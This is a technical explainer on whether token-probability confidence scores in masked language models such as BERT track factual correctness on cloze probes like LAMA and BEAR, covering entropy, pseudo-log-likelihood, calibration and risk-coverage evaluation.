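# Token-probability uncertainty and factual correctness in masked language models, and the effect of prompt wording

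## Cloze prompts, token probabilities and what it means to track correctness

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides of them. Given the sentence "Paris is the capital of ____.", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a well-trained model should assign most of that probability to "France". Since 2019, researchers have used blanks like this one to find out which facts the models learned from their training text. Most of the early work checked only whether the most probable word was correct. The probabilities also show whether the model strongly favored one word or rated several about equally. They don't show by themselves how well that spread indicates a correct answer, or how much of it comes from the wording of the sentence.

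*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google model of that name, which most studies of factual blanks use. The second model they test is usually RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that was trained differently.

### From a blank to a probability for every word

The training task requires only unlabeled text. BERT was trained on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. Software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. It then picks 15% of the tokens at random as targets for the model to predict. In 80% of cases it replaces the target with a special mask token, in 10% it substitutes a random token, and in the remaining 10% it leaves the target unchanged. This mixture is used because the mask token never occurs when people later use the model for other tasks, so a model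 that could make predictions only at mask tokens would be less useful.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the arithmetic at each target. The network reads the whole damaged sentence and computes a vector for the hidden position (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) that depends on the words to the left and to the right. Multiplying this vector by a learned matrix gives one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary $V$. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

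$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{u_v}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three words, with logits of 5, 4 and 2, their probabilities would be about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. The probabilities add up to one whatever the input, and no token stands for "none of these". Even for a sentence about a person who never existed, the model therefore spreads a total probability of 100% over the words in its vocabulary.

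The loss at a target is $-\ln P(w)$, where $w$ is the removed token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. A causal language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, trains with the same loss but predicts each token from the tokens before it.

### The LAMA probe

To test a model on facts, researchers usually start from a knowledge base such as Wikidata, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital-of, France). For each relation, they write a template with slots for the subject and object, such as "X is the capital of Y." Replacing X with the subject and Y with the mask token produces a cloze (fill-in-the-blank) prompt.

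The method goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which used it to build a test called LAMA. LAMA's main part holds 34,039 facts in 41 relations from T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples with matching Wikipedia text. The team wrote one template per relation by hand and gave the models no further training. They measured precision at k, which scores a fact 1 if the right object is among the k most probable tokens and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores within each relation and then across relations. They kept only facts whose object is a single token, and had every model rank the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared.

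BERT-large ranked the right object first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts and BERT-base for 31.1%. The best of the other models, the left-to-right Transformer-XL, reached 18.3%. These results attracted attention at the time, though a rule that always gives a relation's most common object would have scored 22.0%. Accuracy also varied with the kind of fact. BERT-large scored 74.5% on the two one-to-one relations, which include capitals, but only 1.4% on dates of birth, which came from a smaller collection. The right object was among the top ten words about 60% of the time and among the top hundred 80% of the time, so it often ranked fairly high even when a wrong word came first.

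Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, describe LAMA as one of the earliest and most widely used probes of its kind. Its data have held up less well than its method. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that "Antarctica" is the right answer for 72% of the facts in the relation that links a place to its continent, because random sampling from Wikidata pulled in many small polar islands. They also object to relations with several right answers. For "Germany shares a border with ____", the expected answer in LAMA is Poland, and they say that Denmark is marked wrong. Petroni and colleagues removed other valid objects from the ranking before scoring, but that can only help where the data list them.

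### What the answer competes against

Marking an answer right or wrong requires a candidate set, the words or phrases from which the model's answer is chosen. LAMA's set includes nearly the whole vocabulary, which can affect whether the model gets credit. In an example from Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large's top answer for "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ____" was Manila, followed by Philippines, February, December and Argentina. The database lists Philippines, so the model gets no credit. If the candidates had included only countries, Philippines would have ranked first.

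Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, applied this restriction systematically. In their typed querying, the candidates are all the objects that occur with the relation, so the candidates for a birthplace prompt are all places. Without this restriction, multilingual BERT tends to complete "X was born in ____" with a year. They argue that a score over the whole vocabulary depends partly on whether the model recognises which type of word the template calls for, and on how well the word fits the grammar. Their method also handles multi-token names by using several mask tokens in the prompt. For these names, average precision at 1 across 53 languages rose from 0.03 with open querying to 0.17 with typed querying.

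BEAR, the test by Wiland and colleagues, gives each of its 7,731 facts a fixed list of answer options, exactly one of them right, instead of a blank. The software writes out a full sentence for every option and ranks the sentences by log-likelihood. For masked models it substitutes the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is calculated by hiding each token in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens. Answers can therefore be any length, whereas a single-token test would exclude the 88% of UN member country names that RoBERTa's tokenizer splits.

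The choice of candidates affects an answer's probability as well as whether it is marked correct. In the worked example from *BEAR*, the sentence naming Kampala as Uganda's capital scores −6.2, and the versions with Bandar Seri Begawan, Thimphu and Buenos Aires score −7.1, −8.4 and −9.8. A softmax over these four scores gives Kampala a probability of 0.65. Removing Bandar Seri Begawan raises that to 0.88 without any change to the model, so the probability means little unless one knows the other candidates.

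Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, ran BEAR on a wide range of current and older models. BERT-large picked the right option for 19.3% of the facts, and ModernBERT-large, a newer masked model, for 22.0%. Llama 3.1, a causal model with 8 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as either, reached 62.2%. (BERT-large's 19.3% here isn't comparable with its 32.3% on LAMA, because the two tests use different facts and candidates.) Masked models are no longer the strongest stores of facts, but they remain convenient for studying uncertainty because a single pass gives the whole distribution at a blank.

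### Entropy

Entropy condenses that distribution into a single number. For a candidate set $C$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{c \in C} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

and its unit is the bit. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2$ of the number of candidates, when all are equally likely. That maximum is 5.9 bits for a list of sixty options and 14.9 bits for BERT's vocabulary of 30,000, so entropies from different candidate sets do not compare directly.

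Suppose a prompt about a composer's birthplace gives Florence 0.5, Rome 0.25, Naples 0.125, and Milan and Bologna 0.0625 each. The logarithms are whole numbers here, and the sum is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 2 \times (0.0625 \times 4) = 1.875 \text{ bits}$$

Since $2^{1.875}$ is about 3.7, the spread is equivalent to that of 3.7 equally likely words.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which words they belong to. If the composer came from Florence, the model's top answer is right. Swapping the probabilities of Florence and Bologna would make the top answer wrong but leave the entropy at 1.875 bits. Any link between low entropy and true answers therefore depends on how real models behave, and only experiments can establish it. The same is true of other confidence scores, such as the probability of the top word.

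### Two senses of tracking correctness

In some of its LAMA outputs, BERT-large gives a high probability to a correct answer and a lower one to a wrong answer. If the published scores are natural logarithms, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.61 as the place where Adolphe Adam died, which is correct, and London, its second choice, 0.03. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gives Rome and Florence about 0.17 each and ranks Rome first, although Florence is correct. But for "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", it gives 0.74 to "dogs" and 0.09 to the expected answer, "dog", so its confident answer counts as wrong only because it is plural.

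To say that confidence "tracks" correctness can mean either of two things. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, separate them plainly. Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank true claims above false ones. Calibration means that the number can be read as a chance of being right, so that of the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct. Four answers are enough to pull them apart:

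| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since half the answers are right and each has a score of 50%, but it is useless for deciding which ones to trust. Score B ranks both right answers at the top, so a cut-off at 0.96 would remove every error, but its average of 0.96 is nearly double the true success rate. Rescaling B with some marked answers can calibrate it, but rescaling A doesn't help because every answer would still have the same score.

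Calibration and discrimination can also rank real scores in opposite orders. On true and false statements in English, *Truth in Contrast* reports a calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.12 for a standard score, maximum sequence probability, and 0.48 for perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the model. But perplexity discriminated better, ranking a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 72% of the time, compared with 55% for maximum sequence probability and 50% for chance. The test used a causal model, and part of perplexity's large calibration error may come from how the team rescaled it to fit between 0 and 1. Discrimination does not depend on such choices of scale, which is a good reason to look at it first.

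That 50% baseline has a name in the literature, an AUC of 0.5, where AUC is the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on it:

$$\left|\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of right answers and $I$ is the mutual information between score and correctness, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A score with almost no information about correctness must rank answers almost at random. The paper then constructs a case in which entropy is such a score. A model chooses between a right and a wrong response that diverge at one decisive word and are equally predictable afterwards, so both have the same entropy profile. The construction proves that entropy can fail completely,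 but it doesn't establish how often that happens, either in causal models or when BERT fills in a blank.

### Why a probable word need not be a true one

If training had succeeded perfectly, the probability of a word at a blank would equal how often that word fills that blank in text like the training text. The model would be calibrated to word frequency, which is different from factual correctness. The two largely agree where the text mostly states truths, as Wikipedia does, and BERT's better results on LAMA depend on that agreement. But a word can also fit a blank for reasons other than being the true answer.

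Grammar and topic also affect token probabilities. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as a mixture of how likely anyone is to express its message and how well-formed the wording is. The causal model GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the faulty "The moon emerge", presumably because people write more often about one moon than about several. Neither factor measures whether a sentence is true. A prompt template can also raise the probability of certain answers whatever the subject.

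Models may rely heavily on word association to complete factual prompts. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, take the prompt "Barack Obama was born in ____" and ask whether a model supplies the place that appears most often near Obama's name. In their example, that place is Chicago, where he made his career, and the word "born" has no effect on the answer. A model might also supply whatever most often follows "was born in", regardless of the person named. They found significant effects of both kinds of co-occurrence across 32 pretrained models. They estimated these effects from existing data, without retraining the models on altered text, so the causal claim depends on their assumptions about what influences what. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual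 Knowledge?*, used a different method and reached a compatible result. They found that models depended more on nearby and frequently co-occurring words than on the words that determine the fact, even though the latter were the better guide to the correct answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting the distribution of text leads to errors even if every training sentence is true. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after this training. The theorem concerns models that generate whole texts, so it applies to filling a single blank only by analogy, but BERT also did worst on dates of birth in LAMA.

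Relying on association is sometimes reasonable. Elazar and colleagues accept that when a fact is missing from the training text, an educated guess is the best any model can do. Their example is guessing from Enrico Fermi's Italian name that he was born in Rome. That guess is correct, but a model relying on the name alone would have given Rome the same probability if Fermi had been born in Turin.

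## Turning the distribution at the blank into a confidence score

A confidence score reduces the distribution at the blank to a single number, so a system can give its top answer when the score passes a threshold and reply "don't know" otherwise. In *Selective-LAMA*, Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023) collected seven confidence scores that use only a masked model's own output, with no extra training or outside source of facts. Entropy isn't on their list but meets the same conditions. The scores depend on different features of the distribution, so they can differ on which of two answers is safer to trust.

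### Scores from one pass

The simplest score is the log probability of the top word, $\ln P(w_1)$. It ranks answers exactly as the probability itself does, and it ignores how the remaining probability is divided. The gap score compares the top word with the runner-up, $w_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \ln P(w_1) - \ln P(w_2)$$

A large gap means that the most probable word has a much higher probability than the second most probable. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the candidates and is higher when they are spread widely, so low entropy counts as high confidence.

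The table applies all three to invented distributions. Prompt A repeats the composer's birthplace from the earlier entropy example.

| Prompt | Probabilities | Log of top probability | Gap | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0625 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.88 |
| B | 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| C | 0.4, then twelve words at 0.05 each | −0.92 | 2.08 | 3.12 |

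The top-word score ties A with B and puts C last. The gap between the top two probabilities ranks C as the most confident answer and B as the least. Entropy reverses that order because B has only two serious candidates, while C has many weak ones. These calculations don't show which pattern more often accompanies a right answer.

Each score also has a weakness. The gap depends only on the top two words, so a top word with a probability of only 0.04 gets the same 2.08 as prompt C if the runner-up has 0.005. Entropy is sensitive to the long tail of the vocabulary. If a model gave one word 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 evenly over 30,000 words, the entropy would be 1.96 bits, higher than for prompt B, where two words have nearly equal probabilities. A shorter candidate list removes most of that tail.

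Kissling and colleagues use a margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities rather than between their logarithms. It is 0.25 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.35 for C. Unlike the gap, the margin can't be large when the top probability is small. But the gap has the advantage of staying the same when a candidate ranked third or lower is deleted, because the softmax denominator cancels and leaves the difference between two logits. Such a deletion would raise the top probability and usually widen the margin.

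### Scores from repeated passes

During training, the software switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each step, a technique known as dropout. People normally turn dropout off afterwards. Leaving it on gives a slightly different network on every pass, and the variation between passes offers a rough check on how firmly the training has fixed an answer. Yoshikawa and Okazaki ran each prompt 30 times in this way and computed two scores from the $M$ probabilities of the top word:

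$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P^{(m)}(w_1) \qquad\qquad -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(P^{(m)}(w_1) - \bar{p}\right)^2$$

The mean is high when an answer stays probable across the altered networks. If passes through three of them give Florence probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its mean is 0.5. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between the networks, but it can't remove a bias they all share, such as a template's tendency to favour one city.

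The variance score carries a minus sign so that steadier answers score higher. Florence's variance is 0.0067. A word with probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 varies more in relative terms, yet its variance is 0.000067, a hundred times smaller. Probabilities close to zero can vary only a little, so improbable answers receive high confidence scores. Yoshikawa and Okazaki saw an extreme version of this when they used the scores to choose answers as well as to grade them. BERT-base was right about 24% of the time when answers were chosen by mean probability under dropout, and 0.1% of the time when they were chosen by low variance.

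Another of their scores tests whether the top word survives a change of yardstick. It takes the 100 most probable words, puts each into the blank, and ranks the completed sentences by their average log probability per token, hiding each token in turn. If the original top word comes out at rank $r$, the score is

$$\log_2 100 - \log_2 r$$

The score is 6.64 for a word that stays first, 5.64 for one that drops to second and 3.32 for one that drops to tenth. Because only the rank matters, a word that barely stays first scores the same as one that leads by a wide margin. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since 100 versions of an eight-token sentence require 800 passes.

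Rescoring can change which answers look most certain. Among BERT-base's 100 birthplace answers with the highest token probability, Budapest appeared 18 times and Prague 10 times, while London was not among the ten most frequent. Among the 100 with the highest rescoring ranks, London was the most frequent, appearing 30 times. Both lists were heavily concentrated on a few cities, so rescoring changed which cities were most common.

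The last score measures how much the subject contributed. It subtracts the top word's probability when a mask token replaces the subject from its probability in the full prompt:

$$P(w_1 \mid \text{full prompt}) - P(w_1 \mid \text{subject hidden})$$

If "____ was born in ____" gives Florence a probability of 0.1 without the composer's name, the score for prompt A is 0.4. If the template alone gives Florence 0.45, the score falls to 0.05 because the name adds almost nothing. Subtracting the template's probability also penalizes correct answers that the template sometimes favors. If a template gives London 0.3 for everyone, the score for someone born in London can't exceed 0.7, even if the model gives London a probability of 1 when the name is included.

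Yoshikawa and Okazaki describe this score as a comparison of log probabilities, but their printed formula subtracts plain probabilities. The two versions can rank answers in opposite orders. An answer whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 gains 0.2 in probability and 0.51 in log probability, while one that rises from 0.001 to 0.1 gains only 0.099 in probability but 4.6 in log probability.

### Answers longer than one token

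The scores so far apply to answers that fill a single blank. For longer answers, researchers usually score whole sentences, as in BEAR. A causal model's probability for a sentence is exactly the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Multiplying a masked model's token probabilities doesn't give the probability of the sentence, because the model predicts each token from the tokens on both sides.

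Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, made the pseudo-log-likelihood a standard substitute:

$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t} \ln P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

Here $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ hidden and every other token visible. The paper used the score to choose the most fluent of several candidate transcripts or translations, and it worked well for that. The paper's example of "San Francisco" shows how the score differs from a true log-likelihood. GPT-2, a causal model, gives "San" a log probability of −7.749 and then "Francisco" −0.944, for a total of −8.693, or about 1 in 6,000. RoBERTa-large predicts each word with the other visible, giving "San" −0.006 and "Francisco" −1.000. The total is −1.006, which would correspond to a probability of 37%.

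A name gets a high total when its parts fit together well. Salazar and colleagues count this as a strength, because rare but well-formed names don't lose out to common words. It is a risk for a confidence score, because the name gets that high total whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess from the other two even when the whole word is surprising. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) correct for this in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* by hiding the later pieces of a word along with the target piece. The model then predicts "so" from the surrounding sentence alone, "uven" with "so" visible, and "ir" with both visible. Hiding all the pieces every time penalized split words too heavily.

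The correction was tested on 782 pairs of short sentences. Adding tokens to a sentence should normally make it less probable, but with the original method, BERT-base tended to give better scores to sentences with more tokens, because those contained more split words. The correction restored the expected relation. It also strengthened the link between a word's score and its frequency, and brought BERT's scores closer to GPT-2's. But it applies only within a word, so the two words in "San Francisco", or in an answer like "Buenos Aires", still help to predict each other.

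BEAR uses the corrected method to compute a total $\ell_i$ for the sentence with each answer option. Kissling and colleagues then turn the totals into a confidence score with a softmax over the $K$ options:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_i \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Wiland and colleagues justify scoring the whole sentence, and not only the answer, by arguing that the log probability of an answer given the template is that of the full sentence minus that of the template. The template is the same for every option, so subtracting its term can't change the ranking. This is correct for a causal model, and the softmax gives the exact probability of each answer given the rest of the sentence and the list of options. The argument fails for a masked model because, in the pseudo-log-likelihood, the model predicts the template's words and the subject with the candidate answer visible,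 so their terms change from one option to the next.

### Counting the same association twice

A two-token example with made-up numbers shows what this can do to confidence. A sentence consists of a subject $s$ and an object $o$, and the model's probabilities at both positions match the text perfectly. With this subject, object A occurs 70% of the time and object B 30%. Across all subjects, A and B are equally common.

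Hiding only the object gives the correct odds of 70:30. The pseudo-log-likelihood adds a second term, the log probability of the subject given the object. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}$$

so the exponential of the total is

$$e^{\text{PLL}} = P(o \mid s)\,P(s \mid o) = P(o \mid s)^2\,\frac{P(s)}{P(o)}$$

$P(s)$ is the same for both candidates, and so is $P(o)$, because A and B are equally common. Both terms cancel in the softmax, leaving the ratio $0.7^2 : 0.3^2$, or 49:9. The confidence in A is therefore 49/58, or 84%, although the model predicted A at the object with a probability of only 70%. The confidence is higher because the score counts the association between subject and object twice, once at the object and once at the subject.

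The exaggeration depends on the candidates being about equally common. If A were six times as common as B in the text as a whole, dividing by $P(o)$ would turn 49:9 into roughly 8.2:9, and B would have the higher score, at 52%. So the score also favors rare answers. BEAR gives each answer in a relation the same number of test facts, but that doesn't make the answers equally common in the training text.

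The size of the effect will vary in real sentences. A subject of several tokens contributes several terms, but the candidate answer may hardly affect some of them. For example, "Francisco" is easy to predict after "San", whatever comes later.

The derivation also assumes that the model's predictions at the two positions are consistent with a single distribution over sentences, but in practice they may not be. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains why by counting free parameters. With a vocabulary of two words and sentences of two tokens, there are four possible sentences, so three numbers determine all their probabilities. A masked model produces four numbers, one for each combination of position and neighboring word. The model is not constrained to make the fourth consistent with the other three, and the number of surplus parameters grows with vocabulary size and sentence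 length.

In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) hid pairs of tokens in real sentences and compared ways of combining BERT's single-token predictions into a joint distribution. One method multiplies the two predictions and rescales the products to add up to one, as a softmax over pseudo-log-likelihoods does. Another fits the joint distribution whose single-token predictions come closest to BERT's. For neighboring tokens in one set of short sentences, multiplication gave BERT-base a perplexity of 126 per token, which is equivalent to choosing among 126 equally likely tokens. The fitted distribution reached 22, and it was better in all eight comparisons across two datasets and two model sizes. Exact calculation was feasible only for pairs, so the gap for full sentences is unknown.

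Statisticians met a related problem in models of spatial data, where the pseudolikelihood originated. *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) notes that the pseudolikelihood is a probability distribution only if the variables are independent. For a factual prompt, independence would mean that knowing the subject would not help predict the object.

Friel (2012), in *Bayesian inference for Gibbs random fields using composite likelihoods*, studied a generalization of the pseudolikelihood that multiplies the probabilities of overlapping blocks of a grid. This method made estimates of the model's parameter look far too precise. Friel suggests that the overlaps count the same interactions repeatedly, which acts like raising the true likelihood to a power. In the two-token case, that power is two. The parallel is loose because his results concern parameters,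 not words, and the plain pseudolikelihood made estimates look too precise on his larger grid but not on the smaller one.

Kissling and colleagues believe that overconfidence on BEAR is worse in masked models than in causal ones mainly because masked models lack a proper sentence likelihood, though they didn't isolate this cause experimentally. Double counting is one way the lack of a proper likelihood could increase overconfidence.

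### Adding or averaging

An obvious remedy for inflated totals is to divide each by the number of tokens. Suppose two ten-token sentences have totals of −20 and −22. A softmax over the totals gives the first sentence a confidence of 88%, while a softmax over the averages, −2.0 and −2.2, gives it 55%. Dividing by ten shrinks the difference tenfold, which moves the confidence towards an even split but keeps the two sentences in the same order.

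When answers differ in length, averaging their token log probabilities instead of summing them can also change their ranking. Suppose a one-token answer has a log probability of −3, and the tokens of a three-token answer have −4, −0.1 and −0.1. The sums are −3 and −4.2, so the short answer ranks higher. The averages are −3 and −1.4, so the long answer ranks higher, because its last two tokens were easy to guess from its first. Summing is biased toward short answers, since each extra token can only lower the total.

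Kissling and colleagues compared four versions of the score, taking the sum or the average over either the whole sentence or the answer's tokens alone. Averaging gave a lower calibration error but considerably lower accuracy. They doubt the improvement in calibration. With averages over the whole sentence, the confidence of OPT-1.3b, a causal model with 1.3 billion parameters, never rose above 0.5. Low confidence looks well calibrated in a model that is usually wrong, even if the individual scores are uninformative. In accurate models, averaging increased the calibration error because confidence stayed low even for right answers.

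They chose the sum over the whole sentence because it had the best combination of accuracy and calibration for both causal and masked models. This is a little surprising for masked models, since scoring only a single-token answer would avoid the double counting. One possible explanation is that dividing by $P(o)$ lowers the scores of answers that are common everywhere, which might help to pick the right one even though it distorts the confidence.

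### Synonyms and several right answers

A softmax makes all candidates compete, including those that mean the same thing. Suppose a model completes a prompt with "Britain" at 0.35, "UK" at 0.30 and "France" at 0.35. The entropy over the words is

$$2 \times 0.35 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.35} + 0.30 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.30} = 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

and the gap between the top two words is zero. Adding up the two names for the same country gives 0.65 against 0.35, and the entropy over meanings is 0.93 bits. The other 0.65 bits come from uncertainty about which name to use, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Kauf and Ivanova list this among the limits of their own method: a sentence about a computer can lose probability merely because "laptop" would also fit.

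A fixed list with one name per country only hides the problem. If the list leaves out "UK", the softmax raises "Britain" and "France" to 0.5 each, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The 0.30 on "UK", which also supported Britain as the answer, is lost. To recover it, the software needs a list of equivalent names so that it can add their probabilities before computing any score.

Grouping different names for the same answer doesn't help when several distinct answers are correct. A model that knew all nine of Germany's neighbors and gave each an equal probability would have an entropy of 3.17 bits at "Germany shares a border with ____", a top probability of 0.11, and a gap of zero between its top two probabilities. Any of the nine answers would be correct. A model guessing at random among nine cities, including the right one, for a country's capital would produce the same three numbers but be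 right only one time in nine. For relations like borders, high entropy may therefore reflect the number of correct answers rather than the model's ignorance.

BEAR avoids the issue because each of its facts has a single right answer. It also excludes relations for which Wikidata's lists of answers are often incomplete, such as what an object is made of. LAMA includes relations like borders, which is a reason to report entropies on LAMA separately for each kind of relation.

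### From token probabilities to event probabilities

One recent proposal changes the question from "which word comes next?" to "would this word be acceptable here?". Several words can be acceptable at once, so the answers don't have to add up to one. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, estimate this event probability by raising the odds of each token according to how many plausible alternatives it has:

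$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = e^{C}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$C$ is the entropy, in natural-log units, of the most probable tokens that together hold, for example, 95% of the probability, and $e^{C}$ is the effective number of plausible words. If Germany's nine neighbors are equally likely, each has a token probability of 1/9 (0.11), or odds of 1 to 8. $e^{C}$ is then 9, and multiplying the odds by it gives 9 to 8, which is an event probability of 0.53 for each country.

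The paper's example is "airplane", which has a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". With roughly 53 and 61 effective alternatives, respectively, the formula gives scores of 0.23 and 0.002. (The paper prints 0.58 and 0.001, which do not follow from its formula.) In both pairs, the score is much higher for the sentence with "not", but even there the token probability of an acceptable word is only 0.0055.

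The choice of $C$ affects the results. Richardson and colleagues used event probabilities to test whether causal models satisfy logical constraints, such as that a city can't be in two countries. Gemma-3-12B passed that test in about 20% of cases with the offset described above, and in 59% when $C$ was the logarithm of a simple count of the plausible tokens. The formula needs only a distribution over single tokens, so it would work at a blank, but they didn't test the method on masked models or as a predictor of factual accuracy.

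Rescaling removes the penalty for having many right answers, but the rescaled score does not distinguish many right answers from many guesses. A model choosing at random among nine cities would also get 0.53 for each.

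## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

If right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, a system can avoid errors by not answering when the score is low. Researchers call this selective prediction. At a given threshold, coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) note in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that such measures generally depend only on how a score ranks the answers. These measures therefore test discrimination, not calibration.

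### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model answers five questions and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk, or error rate, is 0 if the model gives only its first one or two answers, 1/3 if it gives three, 1/4 if it gives four and 2/5 if it gives all five. The area under the curve is the average of these five risks, 0.197, and a smaller area is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the expected risk when someone picks the coverage at random.

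An area is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on accuracy. A model that is usually wrong has a large area however good its confidence score is. Two reference values help. Let $a$ be the share of right answers in a large test set. If the order is random, the expected error rate is $1-a$ at every coverage, so the area is also $1-a$. A perfect score ranks all the right answers first, which keeps the risk at zero until coverage reaches $a$. At a higher coverage $c$, the system has also given $c-a$ wrong answers, so the risk is $1-a/c$ and the area is

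$$\int_a^1 \left(1-\frac{a}{c}\right)dc = 1-a+a\ln a$$

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, derived this value and subtracted it from the measured area. Dividing by the distance between the two reference values makes the result easier to read:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{A_{\text{random}}-A}{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{perfect}}}$$

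The share is 100% for a perfect ranking, 0% for a random one and negative for one worse than random. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reverses this scale, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

The area gives errors near the top of the ranking much more weight than errors near the bottom. In the five-question example, an error in first place would count in all five error rates and add 2.28 to their sum, while an error in last place would add 0.2. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this weighting as excessive and points out that subtracting the perfect area doesn't fully remove the influence of accuracy. Comparisons between tests are therefore safest when the model is about equally accurate on both.

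### Seven scores on LAMA

Yoshikawa and Okazaki measured these areas for BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base on all four parts of LAMA: the T-REx facts, Google-RE (dates of birth and places of birth and death), ConceptNet (common-sense relations) and SQuAD (quiz-style questions rewritten as cloze prompts). The answer was always the most probable token in the vocabulary, and only the score used to rank the answers changed. The seventh score, also used for rescoring, is the average log probability of the tokens in the completed sentence.

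The table shows the areas over all the data, with the share closed in parentheses. The shares are based on accuracies of 24.3%, 26.1% and 20.2%. The template-difference score has no overall figure because the SQuAD prompts have no marked subject to hide.

| Score | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of top probability | 0.545 (62%) | 0.506 (66%) | 0.599 (62%) |
| Gap | 0.548 (61%) | 0.525 (61%) | 0.610 (58%) |
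| Dropout mean | 0.543 (62%) | 0.504 (67%) | 0.599 (62%) |
| Rescoring rank | 0.633 (36%) | 0.609 (37%) | 0.669 (40%) |
| Sentence average | 0.652 (31%) | 0.614 (36%) | 0.716 (25%) |
| Dropout variance | 0.886 (−38%) | 0.858 (−34%) | 0.923 (−39%) |
| *Random ranking* | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.798 |
| *Perfect ranking* | 0.413 | 0.388 | 0.474 |

In all three models, ranking answers by the probability of the top word gets over 60% of the way from random to perfect separation of right and wrong answers. Many wrong answers still rank above right ones. Averaging over 30 dropout passes increases the area under the curve by at most 0.002, which hardly justifies the extra computation.

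The sentence average does much worse as a confidence score than as a way of choosing answers. When Yoshikawa and Okazaki used it to pick among BERT-base's 100 most probable tokens, they chose the right answer 24.1% of the time, almost the same as with token probability. The candidate sentences for each question had the same subject and template. Ranking answers to different questions requires comparing sentences about different subjects, so the average probably also depends on how predictable each subject's name is.

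The results also vary between datasets. These are the shares closed for BERT-base:

| Score | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of top probability | 52% | 63% | 54% | 38% |
| Gap | 42% | 65% | 44% | 24% |
| Dropout mean | 52% | 64% | 52% | 35% |
| Template difference | 51% | 64% | 21% | – |
| Rescoring rank | 26% | 30% | 3% | 22% |
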